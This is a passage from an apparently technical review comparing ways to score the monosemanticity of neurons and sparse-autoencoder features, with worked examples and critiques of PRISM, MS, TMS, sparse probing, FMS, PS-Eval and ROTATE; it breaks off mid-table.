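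Kopf and colleagues also tested the descriptions' accuracy. A language model wrote ten texts to fit each description, and they measured how often such a text activated the neuron more strongly than a random text did. A useless description would score 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions from OpenAI's method.

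However, choosing the best of five favours PRISM. With ten independent texts, the score of a useless description would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, but the average over all five of its descriptions was 0.65, about the same as for single descriptions. For SAE features in Gemma, even the best of five scored 0.54, below Neuronpedia's 0.62. PRISM therefore seems to find at least one good description for many neurons, but some of its five clusters may not correspond to anything the neuron responds to.

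The number of clusters is always five, so a neuron that responds to seven concepts can't have a description for each. The paper acknowledges that the clusters may miss important concepts.

### Where the clusters come from

All five clustering methods start with strong activations, so they share the main weakness of top-activating examples. The table shows which inputs each one uses and whether those inputs would include concept B of the invented neuron.

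| Method | Inputs | Would they include B? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron embeddings | Up to 100 examples above 75% of the maximum | No |
| SemanticLens | About 30 top images | No |
| Polysemanticity Index | Top 50 image patches | No |
| DUNE | Top $k$ places in the images | Only if $k$ is above 1,250 |
| PRISM | 1,000 texts from the top 1% by average activation | Possibly |

PRISM is an exception because it ranks texts by their average activation rather than their highest activation. A text with three B tokens of strength 3 has a total activation of 9 and ranks above a text of the same length with a single A token of strength 7. But a concept that activates a neuron strongly on one token in a long text may never reach the top 1%.

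Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their index may miss polysemanticity at moderate activations. One could instead apply any of these methods to inputs from the whole activation range, and clustering would make the larger sample manageable. The clusters would then be evidence about the whole neuron, although weak activations might be noisier and harder to cluster.

### Weighting every pair of inputs

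The MonoSemanticity Score, or MS, uses every input in the dataset and gives strong activations more weight. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the formula as the released code computes it:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \tilde a_i\, \tilde a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} \tilde a_i\, \tilde a_j}$$

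Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, and $\tilde a_i$ is the unit's activation on input $i$, rescaled so that the lowest activation in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A pair has a large weight only if both inputs activate the unit strongly.

Suppose a feature has activations of 1.0 and 0.9 on two images of concept A, 0.3 and 0.2 on two images of concept B, and 0 on everything else. The similarity is 0.9 between images of the same concept and 0.2 between images of different concepts.

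| Pairs | Total weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The two A images | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| One A and one B (four pairs) | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| The two B images | 0.06 | 0.9 |

The score is $(0.96 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.2) / 1.91 \approx 0.55$. Comparing only the top two images would give 0.90, and an unweighted average over all six pairs would give 0.43. So MS reflects the second concept, which the top examples don't show, but the weighting reduces its influence.

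The images with zero activation add nothing to the sums, but they lower the score in this example. Without them, the lowest activation would be 0.2, rescaling would turn it into 0, and the score would rise to 0.75.

For the invented neuron, with the same similarities, the result depends heavily on how one averages:

| Average similarity over | B's mean is 3 | B's mean is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 examples | 0.90 | 0.90 |
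| All firings, weighted by activation (MS) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| All firings, equally weighted | 0.77 | 0.77 |

MS is lower when B is weaker, even though one might then reasonably dismiss B as background noise, because MS depends on how evenly the concepts share the total activation. B supplies 79% of the activation when its mean is 3 and 28% when its mean is 0.3, which is closer to an even split. For two concepts with these similarities, MS reaches its minimum of 0.55 when each supplies half. A difference between 0.62 and 0.67 therefore doesn't show that one neuron is more polysemantic than another.

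Like clarity, MS can't distinguish a mixture of two concepts from one concept whose images are only moderately alike. When a neuron's score is low, clustering its inputs could show which case applies.

Pach and colleagues report that SAEs increased the score for vision-language models mainly because the SAEs' features were sparse and numerous. Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small group of features must reconstruct the activations by itself, scored highest. This advantage may not be general, since the three types of SAE that Benson and colleagues trained on satellite data had average scores within 0.01 of each other. A large human study gave evidence that the score agrees with human perception. Pach and colleagues leave the extension to text for future work.

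### The score of a unit that fires everywhere

If a unit has the same positive activation on every input, every pair of inputs has equal weight, and MS equals the average similarity of the pairs in the dataset. Benson and colleagues call this the uniform level. In their satellite images it was 0.262, so even a unit that distinguishes nothing would score above 0.

The level of MS depends on the encoder, because some encoders give all images fairly similar vectors. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between images in Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. When the same SAEs were scored with each encoder, CLIP always gave the highest MS and DINOv3 the lowest.

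Comparing scores from different encoders can therefore be badly misleading. One correction would be to subtract the uniform level $u$ and divide by $1 - u$, so that a unit that fires equally everywhere scores 0 and a perfectly coherent one scores 1. A feature with an MS of 0.60 under CLIP would then score 0.17, and a feature with 0.30 under DINOv3 would score 0.25, which reverses their order. The encoders would still differ in which images they treat as similar. An encoder that places all mammals close together will score a feature for mammals above one that separates species, as would a judge with a broad idea of a concept.

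The uniform level also affects comparisons between neurons and SAE features, because of the rescaling. An SAE feature is zero on most inputs, and those inputs get no weight. Suppose a neuron's activations range from −10 to 10, and it is at 10 on 1,000 images of one concept and near 0 on 99,000 others. Rescaling turns 0 into 0.5, so the 1,000 images supply only 2% of the total weight and the score is almost exactly the uniform level. The neuron's top-activating examples would all show one concept, but its MS would be about the same as if it distinguished nothing.

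Even GELU, which never goes below about −0.17, can cause this. If a neuron with a maximum of 10 fires on 1% of inputs with an average activation of 3 and is 0 on the rest, the inactive inputs supply about 84% of the weight. Setting negative activations to zero before rescaling would solve the problem for such neurons, but would ignore whatever the negative values mean.

This may partly explain why Benson and colleagues found that the individual entries of their original vectors scored 0.265 on average, almost exactly the uniform level. The vectors come from AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite imagery for each 10-metre square of land. SAE features trained on them scored between 0.463 and 0.472. Some of that gap is probably real, but some of it arises because the entries are dense and the features sparse.

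To find out how much of the score comes from sparsity alone, Benson and colleagues trained an SAE with random, fixed feature directions, so that only its encoder could learn. Its features scored 0.437. After subtracting the uniform level from both scores, that is 83–87% of what the fully trained SAEs achieved. On a second set of satellite vectors, Tessera, the figure was 64–66%. Every trained SAE scored higher on average than the random ones, so learning the directions helps, but most of the score doesn't depend on it. As with the random directions in BERT, a high score shows that the inputs are alike, but it's weak evidence that the SAE found a concept the original model uses.

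The satellite study also shows that the score depends heavily on the choice of similarity measure. A geographic version of the score replaces the similarity of two images with $e^{-d/500}$, where $d$ is the distance between their locations in kilometres. Under this version, the uniform level was 0.008, the random directions scored 0.102 and the trained SAEs scored between 0.125 and 0.140. A feature that fired on airports all over the world would score close to zero, while one that fired on everything in a single region would score highly. With image similarity, the order could easily be reversed for the same features and activations.

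### Comparing inputs without an encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no separate encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, or TMS. It compares inputs by the SAE features they activate. They treat a feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds the feature's average over the training data, so each image becomes a set of active features. The similarity of two images with sets $B_i$ and $B_j$ is

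$$T = \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cap B_j| + \alpha\,|B_i \setminus B_j| + \beta\,|B_j \setminus B_i|}$$

The numerator counts the features the images share, and the last two terms count the features that only one image has. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which gives the Jaccard similarity. A feature's TMS is the average of $T$ over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which that feature is active.

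For example, suppose a feature for wings is active on two pictures of birds, one with the features {wings, beak, feathers, sky} and the other with {wings, beak, feathers, branch}. They share three of five features, so their similarity is 0.6. If it also fires on an aeroplane with {wings, metal, runway, sky}, the aeroplane shares two of six features with the first bird (0.33) and one of seven with the second (0.14). Adding the aeroplane therefore lowers the average similarity between pairs from 0.6 to 0.36.

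Because of its threshold, TMS covers most of the activation range. A sparse feature is inactive on most inputs, so if the training average includes them, the average is very low and nearly every firing passes the threshold. Strong and weak firings then count equally. For the invented neuron, 81% of random pairs would be two B tokens and only 1% would be two A tokens, so TMS would mostly reflect B.

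### How far the two scores agree

The rank correlation between TMS and MS exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs with DINOv3, whose uniform level is low. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 with BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 with CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński conclude that TMS measures much the same thing as MS but is less sensitive to the encoder's geometry.

The agreement with DINOv3 is good evidence that the scores have something in common. The disagreement with CLIP is harder to interpret, because uniformly high scores alone can't cause it. Adding a constant to every feature's score doesn't change a rank correlation, so CLIP must also order the features differently. The correlations don't show which ordering is better.

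A few examples favour TMS over MS. In one, an SAE feature for DINOv3 responded to islands and musical instruments, and another responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The first feature scored higher on TMS (0.12 against 0.05), while both scored about 0.3 on MS, with the second slightly higher. But both features look polysemantic, so the example shows at most that TMS is better at distinguishing a mixture of two things from a mixture of four.

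TMS assumes that inputs which share one concept also share others. This is often true of photographs, where wings tend to appear with beaks and feathers. It is less likely to be true for a feature that responds to the colour red, which might be active on a fire engine, a tomato and a sunset. Such a feature is monosemantic, but its TMS would be low because its images would share few other features. A feature that isn't monosemantic could also have a high TMS, for example if it fires on both snow and shovels and the two usually appear in the same pictures.

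Filus and Pokuciński recognise that the score suits natural images best, and suggest also checking how much the images' original vectors vary, in case features are active together for uninformative reasons. But this variation depends on the model's geometry, a dependence TMS was meant to avoid.

TMS depends on the SAE instead of an encoder. If a larger SAE splits a "feathers" feature into several features for different kinds of bird, two bird pictures may no longer share one, which lowers the TMS of a wing feature even though its own activations haven't changed. TMS also depends on how many features are active per image. Any two compared images share at least the feature being tested, so their similarity is at least 1/19 (0.053) if each has 10 active features, and at least 1/127 (0.008) if each has 64. Some SAEs with 10 active features per image had much higher TMS than those with more, and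 part of the difference may come from this minimum.

To test whether the scores predict anything useful, Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's features, removed the features it relied on most for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. They did this for 18 SAEs per model. For CLIP, when they removed four features, the drop in accuracy correlated more strongly with an SAE's average TMS (0.86) than with MS (0.65). MS was the better predictor for DINOv3 however many features they removed, and for BLIP2 when they removed up to eight.

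The test favours TMS where Filus and Pokuciński expected it to, but it measures how concentrated the information about a class is, which isn't quite the same as monosemanticity. An SAE with few active features per image may concentrate that information in a few places and also have a high TMS, without one causing the other. A more direct test would add the activations of two unrelated features together and see how far each score falls. The sum would be polysemantic by construction, and varying the relative strength of the two features would show when a score stops detecting the weaker one.

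## Scores that start from known concepts

Similarity scores need no list of concepts, but they can't show which concepts a neuron responds to. If the inputs are already labelled with the concepts they contain, researchers can measure the neuron's response to each concept directly. This is easiest in a toy network, where the researcher generates the inputs and so knows every concept in them. Zhang and Wang did this when they tested dominant SAE features on artificial data.

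### A ratio for toy networks

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated inputs from 512 independent features standing in for concepts. Each feature appeared in about one of every 64 inputs, with a random strength between 0 and 1, so an input contained eight features on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 feature strengths into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover the original strengths.

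To test a neuron, they present each feature $j$ alone at full strength, record the neuron's activation $a_j$, and divide the largest activation by the sum of all the positive ones:

$$r = \frac{\max_j a_j}{\sum_{j:\,a_j > 0} a_j}$$

They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when a neuron never fires. With four features, responses of 4, 1, 0 and 0 give a ratio of 0.8, and responses of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 1. A neuron that responds equally to all four features has a ratio of 0.25.

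Jermyn and colleagues count a neuron as monosemantic if its ratio exceeds 0.999, meaning its responses to all but one feature add up to less than 0.1% of the total. They call the threshold arbitrary, but many neurons had a ratio of almost exactly 1, so a slightly different threshold would probably give a similar count.

They then trained networks with 1,024 neurons at several learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. All the networks reached the same loss, but the number of monosemantic neurons differed widely. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four features had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. On this task, a network's loss therefore does not indicate whether its neurons are monosemantic. On a related task, recovering absolute values, the more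 monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

The ratio works well as a strict pass mark but less well as a ranking, because many tiny responses can add up to as much as one large one. A neuron that responds at 4 to one feature and at 0.01 to each of the other 511 scores 0.44, while a neuron that responds to only two features, equally strongly, scores 0.5. Most people would call the second neuron more polysemantic.

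The ratio also does not depend on how often each concept occurs. If the hypothetical neuron responds at 7 to concept A and at 3 to concept B, its ratio is 0.7 whether B makes up 90% of its firings or 1%. The test also presents one feature at a time, so it misses any response to a combination of features.

### Probing real models for a concept

No one has a complete list of the concepts in real text, but researchers can label some of them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used text labeled for over 100 concepts, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word, to study seven Pythia language models. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier (a probe) to predict whether a concept is present from the activations of at most $k$ neurons in a layer. With $k = 1$, the method finds the single neuron that best predicts the concept.

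They judge the probe mainly by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the neuron's firings that contain the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the activations as what is being predicted. High recall with low precision suggests the neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label. For example, one neuron fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles.

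The result depends heavily on which inputs *without* the concept the dataset contains. Suppose the concept is "politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If it contains politicians' names and random words, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people, because few random words refer to people.

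A neuron can score well on a known concept and still respond to many unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on compound words such as "social security" but not on "social" or "security" in other phrases, and found many that separated the two almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One, in the smallest model, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

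Top-activating examples would have been misleading for this neuron too. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", exactly the 80% needed for the neuron to count as interpretable under the rule in the SoLU experiment.

The probes were more successful with properties of a whole text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to respond only to French, to code in the programming language Go, or to US patent documents. One neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. They consider these neurons monosemantic but stress that this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments within code. Proving that the French neuron is monosemantic would require deciding what counts as French and then searching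 billions of tokens for exceptions. A sufficiently rare second concept would not show up in random samples or summary statistics.

A neuron can also have a high F1 score for one concept despite having a *common* second meaning. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of papers on arXiv, a repository of scientific articles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest.

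The test missed the headings for the same reason that random texts miss the ordinary uses of "stop". If titles made up 1 in 10,000 tokens and headings 1.5 in 10,000, a neuron that fired on all of these tokens and no others would have an F1 score for titles of almost 1 on equal numbers of titles and random other tokens, but only 0.57 on the whole corpus. Measuring precision on ordinary text, where concepts have their natural frequencies, fixes this. Here the two meanings are closely related, and one could call the neuron monosemantic under the broader label "headings and titles".

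A probe can only match a neuron to the nearest concept on a list chosen in advance. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the names of athletes in particular sports, they found a neuron for each sport. They then computed each neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary, and found that most of the neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, while the hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

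### Comparing activations between concepts

A probe with one neuron asks whether the neuron distinguishes one concept from everything else in the dataset. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni and colleagues compare the neuron's activations on several labelled concepts at once. If $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the distributions of its activations on $k$ concepts, and $M$ is their average, the concept separability score is

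$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable a value is. The top of the fraction is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all the distributions are identical and reaches $\log_2 k$ if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose there are two concepts and an activation can only be high or low:

| Activations on A | Activations on B | Score |
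|---|---|---|
| Always high | Always low | 1 |
| High 80% of the time | High 20% of the time | 0.53 |
| High 50% of the time | High 50% of the time | 0 |

In the middle row, the average distribution is half high and half low, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each concept's own distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.28, and its square root is 0.53.

Fereidouni and colleagues averaged this score over all the units in a layer of Gemma 2 2B on five labelled datasets. The original units scored between 0.31 and 0.41. An SAE with 16 thousand features scored between 0.43 and 0.65, and one with 65 thousand scored between 0.45 and 0.71.

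Two details of the method make this gap harder to interpret. The original "neurons" are entries of the vector passed between layers, as in the BERT study, not MLP neurons. The method also gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. A sparse feature that fires on only one text in the dataset would meet this condition automatically, so the rule may inflate SAE scores. Leaving out features that fire only a few times would show by how much.

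### Concepts in different ranges of one neuron

The invented neuron would do very well on separability. If it always responded at 7 to A and at 3 to B, its score would be 1, even though the two concepts are unrelated. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, suggesting that a neuron with clearly distinct activations for several concepts may still count as monosemantic.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that such neurons are common. They recorded the activations of units in several language models, including Llama 3.2 3B, on texts labelled with concepts such as "sports" or "business". For nearly every unit in Llama, the activations on one concept were approximately normally distributed. The distributions for different concepts overlapped only a little in the units with the highest activations for a concept, but overlapped more in other units and in the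 early layers.

They assign each concept a range of activations,

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations on that concept, and $\tau$ sets how wide the range is. With $\tau = 2.5$, a concept with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 gets the range from 4.5 to 9.5. A concept with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets the range from 1.75 to 4.25, so the two don't overlap.

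Haider and colleagues still call these neurons polysemantic. The two papers share authors, and the disagreement is more about the word than the findings. The argument for calling the neurons monosemantic is that the activation shows which concept is present, so no information is lost. But the rest of the network has to use that information, which is difficult. A ReLU neuron in a later layer that reads only this value can detect A by firing above 5. It can't detect B, because any such neuron that fires at 3 must also fire at 7 or at 0. Detecting B takes several neurons together. If A and B occur in the same input and their contributions add up to 10, the activation is also indistinguishable from that of a strong instance of A.

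A neuron with one meaning can also have separate activation ranges. A neuron for animal size might output 1 for mice, 3 for dogs and 7 for elephants, which would give it a separability score close to 1. A neuron that responds to two unrelated concepts at different strengths would also score high. It therefore seems best to call a neuron with separate ranges polysemantic unless one graded concept explains their order.

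Neuron 1525 in Llama is a borderline case. Near the mean of its activations on science and technology news, the texts were about computer chips. At the upper end of the range, they were about subscription plans and companies' purchases, and at the lower end they included one about marathon runners. Haider and colleagues show only three short extracts at each point, too few to tell whether the neuron's activation rises with how commercial a technology story is.

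Fereidouni and colleagues have weaker evidence that most units with high activations are polysemantic. They call a unit polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the highest activations for more than one concept. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. But this rule would also count a unit that has high activations on every input, even if it responds to neither concept. For example, one SAE feature they plot had activations between roughly 400 and 560 on all four kinds of news.

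### One feature for each concept

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, add a further requirement, that no *other* feature should represent the concept. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score, or FMS, starts with texts that do or don't contain a concept and has three parts:

- **Capacity:** the accuracy $a_0$ of the best single feature at telling the two kinds of text apart.
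- **Local disentanglement:** $2(a_0 - a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best single feature after removing the first. This is 1 if accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance.
- **Global disentanglement:** 1 minus the average gain in accuracy as a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, uses more and more features.

The score is the capacity multiplied by the average of the local and global parts. For an SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the capacity, which is the best feature's accuracy, was 0.75, and the local and global parts were 0.10 and 0.79. This gives $0.75 \times 0.445 \approx 0.33$. The paper reports 0.34, presumably because of rounding.

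Härle and colleagues also trained a "guided" SAE, with a penalty that forces particular features to match labelled concepts. On toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, it scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary SAE. The guided SAE had an advantage because it learned from labels for the same concepts that the score tests. But the ordinary SAE's low score also reflects how it spreads concepts across features. Its best feature for a concept had an average accuracy of 0.70, and the tree needed 41 features on average to match the guided SAE's single best feature.

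However, the scale is hard to read, because an SAE that has learned nothing about a concept still scores 0.25. Its best feature has an accuracy of 0.5, removing that feature changes nothing, and adding others doesn't help. The local part is therefore 0 and the global part is 1, which gives a score of $0.5 \times 0.5$. The ordinary SAE scored only 0.02 more, although its features were clearly better than chance.

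A greater problem is that a monosemantic feature can score low, because most of the score measures whether only one feature represents the concept. If an SAE has two identical features that both detect toxic language perfectly, the local part is 0 and the score is 0.5, although each feature is monosemantic. Concepts made of several parts cause the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent "living female footballer" by combining these with a neuron for football. No single neuron would predict the combined concept well, so the concept's FMS would be low even if all three neurons were monosemantic.

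### Words with several senses

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use words with more than one meaning as their known concepts in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. Their test, PS-Eval, contains 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in "the space between his teeth".

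For each sentence, Minegishi and colleagues find the SAE feature that is most active on the shared word. The SAE is right if this feature is the same in both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, by default on sentences from the dataset that PS-Eval draws on. An SAE with the original ReLU function had a higher F1 score than one with JumpReLU, and TopK had the lowest. JumpReLU and TopK are newer designs meant to improve the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features. They conclude that improving this balance doesn't necessarily make features more monosemantic.

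The conclusion is plausible, but F1 is a questionable basis for it. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each word, regardless of meaning. It gives the same feature for every pair, so it is right only on the pairs with the same meaning. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67, while random guessing gives 0.5. A higher F1 score can therefore mean that an SAE is less sensitive to meaning.

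They also report that deeper layers had higher specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings that activate different features. This fits the idea that a model computes a word's meaning gradually. But an SAE that activated a different feature for every sentence would have 100% specificity, so one has to read specificity alongside recall.

A feature that fires on "space" in every sense may also be monosemantic, since it responds to one word. And a feature that fires on "space" only in the sense of outer space may also respond to something unrelated, such as recipes, which no pair in PS-Eval would reveal. PS-Eval is therefore a good test of whether an SAE separates senses, but a poor test of whether a particular feature has a single meaning.

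### Concepts missing from the list

A polysemantic neuron can reach the maximum on every score in this section if one of its concepts is missing from the list. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on concepts A and B, the dataset contains A but not B, and no other neuron in the layer detects A. The table gives the scores for this neuron and for one that responds only to C, an unlisted concept that occurs equally often under every label.

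| Score | Neuron for A and B | Neuron for C only |
|---|---|---|
| Toy-model ratio, computed over listed concepts | 1 | 0 |
| F1 of a one-neuron probe for A | 1 | The probe doesn't select it |
| Concept separability | 1 | 0 |
| FMS for A | 1 | The classifier doesn't select it |

The monosemantic neuron gets the worst possible score, and the polysemantic one gets the best. A longer list of concepts makes such mistakes less likely, but the lists in use are short. Fereidouni and colleagues' datasets have between 4 and 14 concepts each, and Härle and colleagues tested 26 concepts in total.

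A useful check is to run the neuron on ordinary text and count how many of its firings the listed concepts account for, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the title neuron. They also recommend looking at top-activating examples in text where the concept should be absent, such as the French neuron's strongest activations on non-French text. Top examples are better suited to finding exceptions in this way than to confirming a theme. This search can still miss concepts that are absent from the corpus.

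### Rare, large activations

One way to avoid needing a list is to look only at the size and frequency of a neuron's activations. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, wanted a score that they could compute while a network was training. For an activation $z$ of a neuron with mean $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$, their Monosemantic Scale is

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

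They reason that a monosemantic neuron fires rarely, because its concept is rare, and that its value is then far from its average.

But rarity and monosemanticity are different properties. If a neuron outputs the same positive value on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, $\phi$ is $(1-p)/p$ whenever it fires. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs therefore scores 99, whether those inputs are all French or half about cats and half about cars. In a corpus that is one-fifth French, a neuron that fires on every French text and nothing else scores only 4.

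Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, checked the score on neurons that sparse probing had selected for particular concepts. These neurons scored much higher on texts with the concept than on other texts, and higher than randomly chosen neurons. This was largely to be expected, because a probe selects neurons whose activations on the concept differ from their activations elsewhere. A more demanding comparison would have included known polysemantic neurons, such as the compound-word neurons, which might score just as highly.

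### Selectivity and model size

In the same study, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 random neurons from each of the Pythia models they tested, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found the labelled concept on which each neuron scored highest. These highest scores were clearly lower in larger models, and they conclude that larger models are less monosemantic.

Dravid and colleagues separate Rosetta Neurons, which have a close match in an independently trained model, from other neurons. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of the total would fall by almost four-fifths. The Rosetta Neurons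 became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons, a growing share of the total, stayed less selective.

The two findings are compatible. Rosetta Neurons make up a smaller share of the neurons in a larger model, so the average over a random sample can fall even as the most selective neurons become more numerous and more selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which concepts compete for neurons. The concepts that reduce the loss most get their own neurons, but as a network grows, the number of less useful concepts that share neurons grows faster.

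Scores may also fall because the labels stay the same while the neurons become more specialised. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that where a small model has one neuron for words in capital letters, a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in code and for shouting. Each would fire on only part of the text labelled "capitals", so its average score on that label would be lower even though its meaning is narrower. In their probes, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people, but about as many to represent parts of speech.

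Dravid and colleagues found no systematic growth in the number of matches between untrained networks, so the matching procedure alone doesn't produce the trend. But a match shows only that a neuron recurs in another model, not that it has one meaning. A neuron without a match could still be monosemantic if the other model divides the same concept differently. Two models might also both learn neurons that combine the same two concepts, and these could match despite having two meanings. Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example shows that training can favour a neuron that fires on both concepts.

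## Evidence from weights and interventions

A corpus or a list of known concepts can leave out one of a neuron's concepts. The neuron's weights don't depend on the text run through the network, so in principle one could work out from them everything the neuron responds to, but they are hard to interpret. Researchers can also use interventions, changing the neuron's activation to see whether the model then behaves as a description of the neuron predicts.

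### Reading weights as lists of words

A language model's final step multiplies the vector that runs between layers by a matrix $U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a neuron's output weights $w$ by the same matrix,

$$z = wU$$

shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score when it fires. Doing this with the input weights gives a rough list of the tokens that drive the neuron, as long as the vector at that layer still represents tokens in much the same way.

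Gerstner and Schütze began with the weights of their OLMo-7B neuron, the one that makes sense only when both of its numbers are negative. Its output weights closely match the vector for "again". Activations related to "again" never exceeded 1.58, while others reached 3.48 and −5.12, so looking only at the strongest activations would have missed this theme. But the weights were a poor guide to the neuron's behaviour on real text. Because the neuron's two sets of input weights are very similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected its two numbers to usually have the same sign. Instead, the gate was positive and the other number negative on 67.7% of tokens.

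### Splitting a neuron's weights

If a neuron has several meanings, its list of tokens will mix them. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the meanings with a method called ROTATE. It searches near the neuron's weights for directions that strongly favour or suppress a small set of tokens. They measure this with excess kurtosis,

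$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary. It is 0 for a normal distribution and large if a few tokens have extreme scores. If a neuron raised 100 tokens out of 100,000 by the same amount and left the rest alone, its kurtosis would be about 995.

To test whether high kurtosis goes with monosemanticity, Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that Hong and colleagues (2025) had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B. This was partly expected, since the concept neurons were already known for their coherent token lists. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on whether the favoured tokens are related, so a neuron that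 favoured fifty tokens about riding and fifty about tax would score 995 too.

ROTATE finds a direction $v$, which they call a vocabulary channel, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the second keeps $v$ close to the neuron's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The method runs 50 searches for each set of weights, masking the tokens with the most extreme scores after each one so that the next search finds something else. For the gate weights of one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, the channels included one for "ride", one for "platform" and one for "school".

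One of their checks makes me cautious about these channels. For 20 neurons, they looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the neuron's original list, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They conclude that the channels bring out tokens that the original list never reaches. But tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the neuron's own weights hardly favour the typical channel token. Perhaps a search like this can find word-like directions near almost any vector. Four runs from different random starts found much the same channels, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because a search could find the same spurious directions each time. We would need to compare the channels with the neuron's behaviour to find out.

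### Do the channels match the neuron's behaviour?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the gate weights. A language model described each channel from both its top 50 tokens and its top-activating examples in a corpus of 2 million tokens. The method finds the channels without any data, but the descriptions rely partly on a corpus.

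The *faithfulness* test used 80 texts written by a language model, 40 that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the first group activated the neuron significantly more strongly. The *completeness* test used 100 of the neuron's 1,000 most activating texts, each paired with the channel that best matched it. For each text, a language model had to pick that channel's description out of five, where the other four described other neurons' channels.

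| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
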